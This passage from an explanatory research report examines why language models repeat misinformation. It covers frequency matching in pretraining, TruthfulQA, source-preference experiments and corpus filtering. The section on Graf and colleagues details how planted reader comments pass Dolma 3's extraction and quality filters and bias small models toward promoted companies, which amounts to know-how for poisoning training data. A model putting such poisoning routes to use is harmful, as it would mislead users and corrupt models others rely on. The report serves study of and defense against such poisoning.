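The first column shows a small-scale data void. The model o3 almost always chose the newspaper's figure when it had one, but always copied the anonymous document when it had nothing else. This supports the idea that gaps in reliable coverage cause much of the problem, at least for these 2025 models. When asked directly, the models could tell which sources were better, but they didn't consistently act on that judgment. In one case, Gemini described a piece of fan fiction in its reasoning as "not a factual source", then included in its summary a grant program that existed only in that story.

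Real articles were harder for the models to tell apart. The researchers paired articles from Reuters with articles from unreliable websites and inserted contradictory details into them. GPT-4o's error rate on these pairs was 29%, compared with an average of 20% on the artificial documents. Gemini's rose from 9% to 24%, partly because it often declined to answer. Fake news sites imitate real ones, so the higher figures are probably the better guide to how the models handle news.

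Propaganda networks also publish the same story many times. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether repetition can outweigh a better source. They gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organizations. The models saw each pair first without sources and then with an invented source for each version. For any version A, the measure was

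source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

where P is the probability the model gives to version A. If naming a government agency as the source raises the probability from 50% to 70%, the preference is 20 percentage points.

The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed the social media version twice and the government version once, all 13 models favored the social media version, even when both copies came from the same user. Repeating the text mattered much more than adding a second user. Two copies from the same user shifted the measured preference by 30 points on average, and two copies from different users shifted it by 34. When the researchers named both users above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government version.

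This could make the Pravda network's copies more effective if several of them reached the model together. But the experiment used small tables of facts, and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning first. Reasoning models did better on the SMeL Test, so they might resist repetition better too. Telling the models in the experiment to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

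An answer can also mislead by hiding disagreement among its sources. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) split an answer into separate claims and check each claim against every retrieved document. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One score is the share of claims in conflict. For the other, they divide the number of documents that contradict each claim by the number that either support or contradict it, then average the results across claims. A claim with three supporting documents and one contradicting document gets 0.25. On a benchmark of 2,293 examples, the method detected conflicts with 93% accuracy.

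The researchers then had three models write 100 short reports each from web pages that disagreed. About half of the claims were in conflict, and asking for balance made little difference. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the share fell from 51.3% to 50.4% with a brief instruction to hedge and to 50.2% with detailed rules. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%. The scoring method may be partly responsible, because it can count a fair sentence such as "A reports X" as taking a side.

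Telling a model about the conflicts worked better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy was 84.9% with search results, 86.8% when it was also told to weigh the evidence, and 89.0% when it received the detected conflicts and answered again. Among the questions with conflicts, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong.

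In one test, a model correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, but it changed its answer because four of the retrieved pages included the false claim that chewing it is illegal too. ConflictScore gives every page the same weight. When the researchers had a model rate the pages' trustworthiness before answering again, accuracy for one open model rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

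## Why training on false text makes a model repeat it

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. GPT-3 answered that they may develop arthritis, which is a common misconception. GPT-3 had no search tool, so it very probably learned the claim in pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting text whether or not the text is true.

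### Matching the proportions in the text

The training software scores each prediction by its loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.01 nats if the model gave that token a probability of 99%, and 4.61 nats if it gave it 1%. Pretraining lowers the average loss across the corpus.

Suppose 100 documents in the corpus answer the same question. Seventy give the same false answer, thirty give the true one, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. If each answer is a single token and the model gives the false one probability q, the average loss is

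L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Probability of the false answer | Probability of the true answer | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 3.23 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.61 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q), which is when q, the probability the model gives the false answer, is 0.7. A model that put 99% on the truth would have a very low loss on the 30 true documents but a loss of 4.61 nats on each of the 70 false ones, and further training would move it toward the false answer. The best prediction gives each answer the same share of the probability as it has of the text, which is called frequency matching.

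The minimum of 0.61 nats is also the semantic entropy of a chatbot that gives the false answer in 70% of new chats and the true one in the rest, because the two formulas are the same. In practice, a chatbot may give the majority answer more than 70% of the time, because its software can favor the most probable tokens. If it always picks the most probable token, it gives an answer with a probability of 70% every time, and it would never repeat a falsehood found in only 30 of the 100 documents.

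The 70 false documents have this effect because they all give the same false answer. If they were split evenly among 14 different false answers, the model would give each one a probability of 5%. The true answer would still have 30%, making it the most probable even though most of the documents were wrong. A chatbot is therefore much more likely to repeat a rumor that people copy in the same form than any one of many rumors that contradict one another.

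Counting web pages for and against a claim gives only a rough idea of what a model has learned. Real models don't reach the lowest possible loss, and a user's question seldom matches the wording of the training documents.

### Why the wording of a question changes the answer

Now suppose 70 of the 100 documents are forum posts, 65 of them false, and 30 are encyclopedia entries, 5 of them false. The totals are the same as before, but a document's style now helps predict its answer.

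| Documents | False | True | Best probability for the false answer | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 65 | 5 | 93% | 0.26 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 5 | 25 | 17% | 0.45 |
| All 100, ignoring style | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0.61 |

A model that uses the style of the text to predict the answer has an average loss of 0.32 nats, about half of what it would have otherwise. Training therefore teaches it to give the false answer after text that resembles a forum post and the true one after text that resembles an encyclopedia. A casually worded question can lead the model to give the false answer even if the question doesn't mention the claim, while a formal question on the same subject gets the right answer.

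An editor who rewrites a reader's question in neat prose may therefore fail to reproduce the false answer the reader got. A better test is to ask the question in both styles, with search off and without including the claim in either version. If the two styles get different answers, and people have published both, the model probably learned both. Post-training should weaken this effect because it teaches the model to answer in an assistant's style however the user writes, but it doesn't erase what the model learned from the forum posts.

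### What TruthfulQA found in 2021

TruthfulQA was the first large test of imitative falsehoods. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false. Even "I have no comment" counted as true, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

The largest GPT-3, with instructions that encouraged it to be truthful, gave the best result, with 58% of its answers true. A person with web access, who answered 250 of the questions, scored 94%. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% for GPT-3 and 87% for the person.

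The surprising result was that larger models did worse. With the standard instructions, GPT-3 scored as follows. (Parameters are, for present purposes, the model's weights.)

| GPT-3 parameters | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |

The smallest model got much of its score from answers that were true but uninformative. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered "You smash a mirror." The largest predicted seven years of bad luck. About 23% of the smallest model's answers were true but uninformative, compared with about 2% of the largest model's. The larger models gave many more false answers, but also slightly more answers that were both true and informative. The headline "Larger models are less truthful" was accurate under the scoring rule, but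 it makes the small models look better informed than they were.

Frequency matching predicts a result like this, because a larger model learns its training text more accurately, including the misconceptions. But the questions might also have confused the largest GPT-3 in some other way. Lin and colleagues tested their early questions on that model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote another 380 without testing them. On those 380, GPT-3's average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.258 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, then rose to 0.284 for the largest. The selection of questions therefore seems to explain the decline between the last two models, but not the decline before that.

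The researchers also changed one to three words in some questions to turn them into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions did not explain the decline on the originals. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, similar models from other developers, also did worse as they got larger, although the questions had not been chosen to make them fail. These results make a good case that many of the errors were imitated from the training text, but Lin and colleagues did not search that text for the false answers.

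Changing the instructions had a larger effect than changing the model's size. Instructions that discouraged truthfulness cut the largest model's score from 20.4% to 12.5%, while instructions that encouraged it raised the score to 58.1%. Most of that gain came from the model declining to answer, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

### What changed in later models

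By 2022 other researchers had tested four newer models. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences and given WebGPT a search engine and a browser. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, was trained on more heavily filtered text. All four scored higher than the original GPT-3, and WebGPT scored highest, though still well below humans.

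On a multiple-choice version of the test, the largest InstructGPT, Gopher and Anthropic models did better than the medium-sized ones. Without the special training for honesty, Anthropic's model still got worse with size, so post-training reversed the trend in that case. The improvement with size was slow at first. Extending a straight line through InstructGPT's scores gives only 48% at 10²⁰ parameters, although Lin and colleagues expected actual progress to be faster.

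Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in the 2026 ConflictScore experiments, but it had search results, which GPT-3 didn't. The questions and their correct answers have also been public since 2021, so later models may have learned them. The decline in accuracy with model size is best treated as a finding about models from GPT-3's period with little or no post-training. TruthfulQA's questions concern long-standing misconceptions with many published corrections, so a high score is little evidence of how a model will handle a recent rumor.

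### One consistent error against many different ones

Frequency matching explains why a model repeats a falsehood that is more common than the truth in its training data, but not what happens when the two are equally common. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

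In one version of the training text, the errors were random. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but the text might give 2x + 11, with an unrelated mistake in the next problem. In the other version, the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem. One such rule, a(b + c) = ab + c, multiplies only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5 here.

Many researchers would then check whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased when an error can take several forms. Suppose a model gives the correct solution 48% and divides the other 52% evenly among 12 wrong ones, about 4.3% each. The correct solution easily beats any one of them, even though the model gives more probability to wrong solutions overall. Krestnikov's measure adds them all up:

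share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over every possible wrong solution)

The share is 48% for this model. A model that reproduces the proportions in the training text has a share of exactly 50%, and a model with a higher share favors the truth more than frequency alone would explain.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
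| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model favored the truth over random errors but not over a consistent false rule. The 48.8% doesn't mean that it favored the false rule, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share was 49.3%.

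The way the test measures accuracy also partly explains why the smallest models score low against random errors. These models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. After training on text with no errors, a 3.5-million-parameter model scored only 64.1% in a similar test, while the 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%.

A second set of math problems gave nearly the same result at 86 million parameters, with 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against a consistent rule. The difference also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions. The 86-million-parameter model got 52.8% right after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rules.

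The effect of adding more false text also depends on whether the errors agree. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one 36.1%, compared with the 20% it would give if it matched the frequencies in its training data. Consistent errors had a much stronger effect on the 3.5-million-parameter model. It rated the false solution as more probable in 72% of test pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rules, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

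Krestnikov also tried ordinary text, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one version, every name had the same replacement throughout, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". This made the altered paragraphs false but consistent with one another. Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs rated the true one as more probable in only 46% to 49% of pairs, no better than chance.

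### The compression explanation and its failure

In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov explained these results by compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes less space to store. Correct mathematics follows a few rules, which take little space, while the model has to memorize each random error separately. A consistent false rule takes about as much space as the true one, so compression would not favor either. On this theory, the more complicated the false rules are, the more strongly training should favor the true ones.

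Krestnikov tested this by assigning each problem one of several false rules at random. The correct solution won in 47% of pairs with one rule and 79% with two. But its share of the probability hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and with ten rules it was only 38.7%. The rise in wins, which had seemed to confirm the theory, came from the model dividing the same probability among more wrong solutions.

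A second experiment made one false rule increasingly complex. The rule added a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication, and the table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. As the table grew, the model's preference for the correct solution over the single wrong one in the training text rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. Its preference for the correct solution over all the wrong ones the table could produce fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that complexity drives the preference and now treats compression only as a possible interpretation.

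Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In another test, the wrong answer depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern the model could learn. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the error was random. But the correct answer still had 65.1% against the wrong answer that the pattern produced. The lower share could mean that the model had moved toward the false answers or become less sure of its arithmetic, and Krestnikov couldn't tell which.

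The one-entry table is an exception. It is a consistent false rule because it always adds the same number, yet the correct solution still scored 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the other steps correct. Perhaps the contrast with the correct steps helped the model, but Krestnikov has no measurements that explain the result. It is therefore too strong to say that models can't filter out consistent falsehoods.

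### How far the mathematics applies to news

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial chatbots, whose models are far larger and go through post-training. The 59.0% figure comes from problems the models had trained on. On new problems, models of the same design showed no clear preference for the truth, even at 413 million parameters. A clear preference appeared only in models of a newer design with at least 418 million parameters.

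News also has less structure than mathematics. Correct solutions are consistent with one another because they all follow the same rules, which may be why they did better than random errors. For arbitrary facts, such as the date of a council vote, the true version may have no advantage except the number of documents that report it.

Larger news stories involve more connected facts. A true account of an election fits with the results, the reactions and the next government, while a careless rumor contradicts them. A well-coordinated propaganda campaign can supply its own false background, which makes it more like the consistent false rule. This is only an analogy, and experiments in which researchers planted false claims in training text test the risk more directly.

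### Learning types of author

The forum and encyclopedia example depends on a model being able to learn which kinds of text tend to be false. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that it does this by learning types of author, which they call personas. Writers who are usually right share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that recognizes these features can predict that the next statement will also be true, even on a new subject.

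Their first evidence comes from Alpaca, an early assistant model. They trained probes on Alpaca's internal numbers as it processed TruthfulQA questions. The probes predicted whether the answer would be true before Alpaca had written any of it. Their F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was about 65%. This is far from reliable but better than guessing, so something in the question had already made a true or a false answer more likely.

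Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca on either true or false answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others. An automated judge rated 39.0% of its answers true before this training, 74.4% after training on true answers and 9.8% after training on false ones. Human graders were stricter but found the same pattern (31.7%, 58.0% and 6.7%). The test questions were about different facts, so Alpaca couldn't have learned the answers from the training questions and had apparently learned whether to give true or false answers.

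Part of this gain may come from Alpaca learning to disagree, because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false premise and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%, so the harmful effect carried over more clearly than the helpful one.

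The researchers also built an artificial version of the problem using invented arithmetic symbols. Each symbol had a true and a false meaning, so it might mean addition to a truthful author and subtraction to an untruthful one. Every equation began with its author's name. In one setup, some authors were usually right about every symbol, while in the other, each author was right about some symbols and wrong about others.

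The model then had to predict how some authors would use a symbol they had not used in the training text. In the first setup, it gave true answers for the truthful author and false ones for the untruthful author. In the second, it gave false answers even for the most truthful author, because the most similar author in the training text was wrong about that symbol. A model can therefore use an author's record as a guide only if authors who are right about one thing tend to be right about others.

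Probes could usually recover both the true and the false answer from the model's internal numbers, whichever author the equation named. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one. If larger models do the same, post-training could make a chatbot more truthful by changing which answer it selects, but the chatbot could still repeat the falsehood when a question is worded differently.

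In real text, authors aren't as clearly marked as reliable or unreliable, and reliable authors make mistakes. A respected newspaper that prints one false report still has all the features of a truthful author, so this mechanism would make the model more likely to treat the error as true. Joshi and colleagues also don't know which features the model uses. If it relies mainly on style, it will treat a propaganda site that imitates a newspaper as reliable.

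### Truth without a recognizable style

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025) show that a model can separate true statements from false ones without stylistic cues. They trained small models on pairs of simple statements that were either both correct or both random. If the first statement is wrong, the second is random too, so a model that detects the error can predict the second better by no longer favoring the correct answer. If half the pairs are correct, this can reduce prediction loss by up to 0.69 nats per pair. The models first memorized the facts and only much later learned to use errors this way.

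False text in the input also affected a larger model, Llama 3 8B, which was 4.55 times less likely to give the correct answer after two false sentences than after two true ones. A user who includes several false claims in a question may therefore get back a falsehood that wasn't in the question.

But in this experiment "true" only means the most frequent answer for a given subject. In the example with 100 documents, that would be the false one. A model could use the same mechanism to treat a common misconception as reliable and its correction as an error. The probes that detected misconceptions in TruthfulQA suggest that larger models learn more than frequency, though those probes transferred poorly to other questions.

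It is also unclear how much falsehoods cluster in real news. Ravfogel and colleagues found that "false" events occurred together in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels they used record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a minister did not resign would count as containing a false event. The finding is therefore weak evidence about misinformation.

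### Learning which sources to believe

Other experiments tested whether a model learns more from some sources than from others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people and trained Llama 2 7B on them. One version of a person's life might be written like a newspaper article and the other like a social media post. After training, the model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability in 60.7% of comparisons. It also favored newspaper style over novel style in 63.9% of comparisons and correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%.

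Li and colleagues think models acquire this preference because formal text usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. They tested this by adding neutral biographies that supported one side or the other. When both styles had equal support, the preference for newspapers almost disappeared. When the novels had nine times as much support as the newspapers, the model favored the novels. So the model had favored newspapers because their style was a sign of agreement with other text. This supports the view that models learn signs of reliability, but it also means that enough false text in agreement could teach a model to favor an unreliable source. Schuster and colleagues found a similar weakness when claims are repeated in the text a model reads as it answers.

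In *Formality is Favored*, the model had already learned in pretraining what a newspaper looks like. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used sources with no prior reputation. They gave famous people random code names and marked each statement linking a code name to a person with one of two meaningless tags. Only statements with the first tag agreed with other training text about the person.

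The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same tags but nothing to check them against. The model learned more from the statements with the reliable tag, so it had changed how it learned based on each source's record. This could help protect a model from a new false claim on a site that has often been wrong.

The effect was small, however, and one result doesn't fit. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the person behind a code name, it did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this. When they combined the two stages of training, the model did better on statements with the reliable tag. For news, the odd result means that a model may find a site with no record as convincing as one with a good record, which would help propagandists who set up new sites.

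*Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes a related benefit of labeling sources. When seven eighths of the training text consisted of useless facts, models learned the useful ones much more slowly. Adding a marker similar to a web address, such as wikipedia.org, to the useful text reduced this slowdown. The result suggests that models can use labels to prioritize what they learn. It doesn't show that labels protect against misinformation, because the useless facts weren't false versions of the useful ones.

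### What larger models do with learned falsehoods

A larger model memorizes more of its training text, including the falsehoods, but it may also be better at recognizing which text is reliable. Li and colleagues found that the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia family. In the experiment with tags, the difference between reliable and unreliable sources first became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was greater in larger models. Memorizing more falsehoods and recognizing reliable text have opposite effects on truthfulness, which may be why results on size have varied. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up to TruthfulQA in which truthfulness first fell and then rose as models got larger.

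Larger models did no better than smaller ones against the consistent false rules in Krestnikov's experiments. Across models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share stayed between 49% and 51% against these rules and between 54% and 57% against random errors. Larger Qwen and Llama models also made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones.

A larger model has a good chance of learning to discount a falsehood that appears mostly in sloppy forum posts. But if newspapers also printed the falsehood and never corrected it, neither its style nor its source distinguishes it from reliable text, and a larger model may memorize it better than a smaller one.

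## How false claims reach the training data and pass its filters

A model tends to repeat falsehoods that are repeated in its training text, so it matters which web pages a developer collects and which it discards. Most of what outsiders know about these choices comes from open projects, which release their training text and the software that produced it.

### From web page to training text

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, the public web archive. Its crawler saves the code of each page it visits, and a monthly release covers roughly two billion pages, according to DFRLab. The crawler doesn't run scripts, so it misses any text that a page needs a script to load. DFRLab checked several pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that distribute state media under other names, and found no article text in any of them.

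*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's newer models, describes how the developers built the Dolma 3 corpus, mostly from 104 of these releases containing 252.6 billion documents. Software extracts the text of each page and drops menus and other boilerplate. Fixed rules then remove pages that repeat themselves or contain common spam phrases. Further steps delete duplicates and filter the rest by language and quality.

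A model learns a claim roughly in proportion to how often its training text makes it, so deleting duplicates affects how much misinformation it learns. The Olmo developers delete exact copies across the whole collection. A rumor that fifty sites copied word for word should then count once, but fifty reworded versions may all remain. FineWeb, another widely used corpus, removes duplicates only within each crawl, so the same article can return in later ones. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, but 58 million after removing duplicates across crawls.

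The Olmo developers also regard a large number of copies as a weak sign of quality, presumably because people copy what they find useful. A widely copied rumor would show the same sign of quality, even if it were false.

### Why the filters miss false claims

To filter the training data for a European language model, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026, *TildeOpen LLM*) discarded a document if it had fewer than 50 words, if punctuation made up less than 1.2% or more than 8% of its characters, or if digits made up more than 11%. Other rules covered capital letters, word length and the share of common words such as "the". If one article correctly reports that Anthropic restored access to its models on July 1, and a copy gives the date as July 10, the copy has only one extra digit, so almost certainly both articles pass or both fail.

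Quality filters are more elaborate, but they don't check facts either. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains that the developer chooses a set of good documents and trains a small classifier to recognize them. The classifier gives every web page a quality score based on how likely it is to belong to that set, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages. If the chosen documents come from an encyclopedia, a fabricated report in sober prose may score higher than an accurate but rambling forum post.

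Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested this on a reconstruction of the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, this means the shares passing the filter differed by no more than about two percentage points at any cutoff. Subject and style mattered much more. In opinion pieces from high school newspapers, articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a 100-point scale than articles about food.

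Many developers now use filters that rate a page's educational value from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Average scores rose in all three filters they tested, from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a passing score of 3, 5% to 7% of the pages passed only after being rewritten. The model may have altered the content of some pages, so these percentages are approximate.

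Polished prose therefore makes a page with a false claim more likely to enter the corpus. In the experiments with conflicting biographies described earlier, it also made a model more likely to adopt a text's claims.

*CORTEX* (2026) describes a newer pipeline that includes factual accuracy among its quality criteria. Its comparison with other pipelines lists no such criterion for DCLM or C4, two well-known corpora. Even a filter designed to assess accuracy will have trouble with news, because a classifier trained before an event has no information about it.

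### Following readers' comments into a corpus

A false claim can reach a corpus through public comments on someone else's website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how often text in such comments would get through. They took saved pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025, replaced the existing comments with test passages averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the Dolma 3 software. They posted nothing on real websites.

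The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The table divides the last one into its three filters.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the fixed rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
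| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages, and a further check for duplicates removed none. The result is about 0.13% of documents, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Wikipedia, by comparison, makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

That comparison is rough. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents left after filtering, so the comment pages would make up a larger share of the finished corpus. But the estimate also assumes that somebody posts on every page with comments. Graf and colleagues separately counted 372,883 such pages and found that only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments from people without an account. If those pages survive filtering as often as the rest, the estimate falls to 0.03%, and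 the websites' spam protection would reduce it further. A comment is also only a small part of its page, whereas a Wikipedia document is all Wikipedia text.

The English filter removed more than half of the pages that reached it, largely because of their language. A developer who wants text in many languages would keep more of them. Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters, so other developers' filters may give different results.

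Comments can enter the training data without a planned campaign. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, slightly more often than pages with test passages. If extraction keeps the original comments as often as the test passages, about 0.18% of crawled pages would add their comments to the corpus, including any rumors. The filters score each page as a whole, so a false comment can pass because the article around it is well written.

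Online advertisements turned out not to be a route into the training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in saved pages and found no text advertisements, because the ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose. In the same study, claims that one company was better than another survived this rewriting in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. Judging by the Wikipedia-style experiment, rewriting may also raise a page's quality score.

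### What the planted text did to small models

Graf and colleagues then trained models of five sizes on Dolma 3 web text with small amounts of planted text that favored one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 questions with answers, put 40 into the training text and kept 20 for testing. The test measured how strongly a model preferred an answer favoring the promoted company to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text scored between 51% and 57%, close to no preference.

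After pretraining, the models went through instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. The tuning data contained no planted text. The table shows how much the planted text raised the score when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Before tuning (points) | After tuning (points) | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
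| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Before tuning, the effect was about the same in models of every size. Tuning removed most of it, especially in the two largest models. Each score is based on only 60 test questions, so the difference between 4% and 14% may be due to chance.

Much less planted text also had an effect. At 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model's score rose by 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 after it, while the smallest model's rose by 3.0 and 1.8. The experiment can't show whether larger models are easier to influence with rare text, because it can't separate the effect of size from that of repetition. Graf and colleagues gave each model training text in proportion to its size, so at the same percentage the largest model processed 20 times as many planted tokens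 as the smallest.

The format of the planted text also mattered. The figures above come from passages laid out as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. When the researchers removed the labels, making the passages look more like ordinary comments, the largest model's score still rose by 18.2 points before tuning. After tuning, it was 0.3 points lower than without planted text, effectively no change.

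These results show that text written as comments can influence a base model, but they are weak evidence about chatbots. The models were tiny by current standards, and the experiments measured a preference between car makers rather than the repetition of a false report about an event. Other planting experiments, described in the next section, tested factual claims and larger models.

### How much unreliable text public corpora contain

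Researchers can't check billions of documents for accuracy, so they count how many come from particular kinds of sources. Li and colleagues counted pages from state media, a category that includes both independent public broadcasters and government-controlled outlets. State media made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. The share of those state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

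The second figure mainly reflects the loss of independent broadcasters. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period. Within that total, controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of English pages to 0.18%, while independent broadcasters such as the BBC fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp drop after mid-2024 to publishers blocking crawlers.

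The classification also affects the result. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, which count Voice of America and Al Jazeera as government-controlled. With labels from 2022, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. Government control doesn't make an article false, and the researchers didn't assess accuracy.

State media are much more prominent in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, compared with 0.2% in Chinese. In both Uyghur and Belarusian, nearly 60% of the state media pages come from controlled outlets.

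Waight, Yang and colleagues found a much higher figure for Chinese using a different method. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), they searched another open corpus, CulturaX, for wording from news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Part of the gap may come from the difference in corpora, but Li and colleagues also counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues could find copies elsewhere. If copies explain much of the gap, a list of banned websites would miss a lot of this text. The overall percentage can also be low even when the percentage is high on the subjects that a government cares about most.

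DFRLab searched the Common Crawl archive for pages from particular propaganda operations. The archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. These pages are still a tiny share of the archive, and developers may filter them out before training.

To test whether a model had trained on archived propaganda, DFRLab gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. In the same test, the model did not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered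 those pages out, or the model may have learned from them without being able to recite them.

### Which news sites shut out AI crawlers

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to specify which crawlers may visit which pages, but crawlers can ignore it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among the sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. For Common Crawl's crawler, the figures in May 2025 were 48% and 3%.

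The gap between reputable and misinformation sites in blocking AI crawlers has widened quickly. In September 2023, 23% of reputable sites and 4.6% of misinformation sites barred an AI crawler. Popularity doesn't fully explain the difference. Among sites with such bans, the two groups had similar popularity profiles only within roughly the 10,000 most visited websites.

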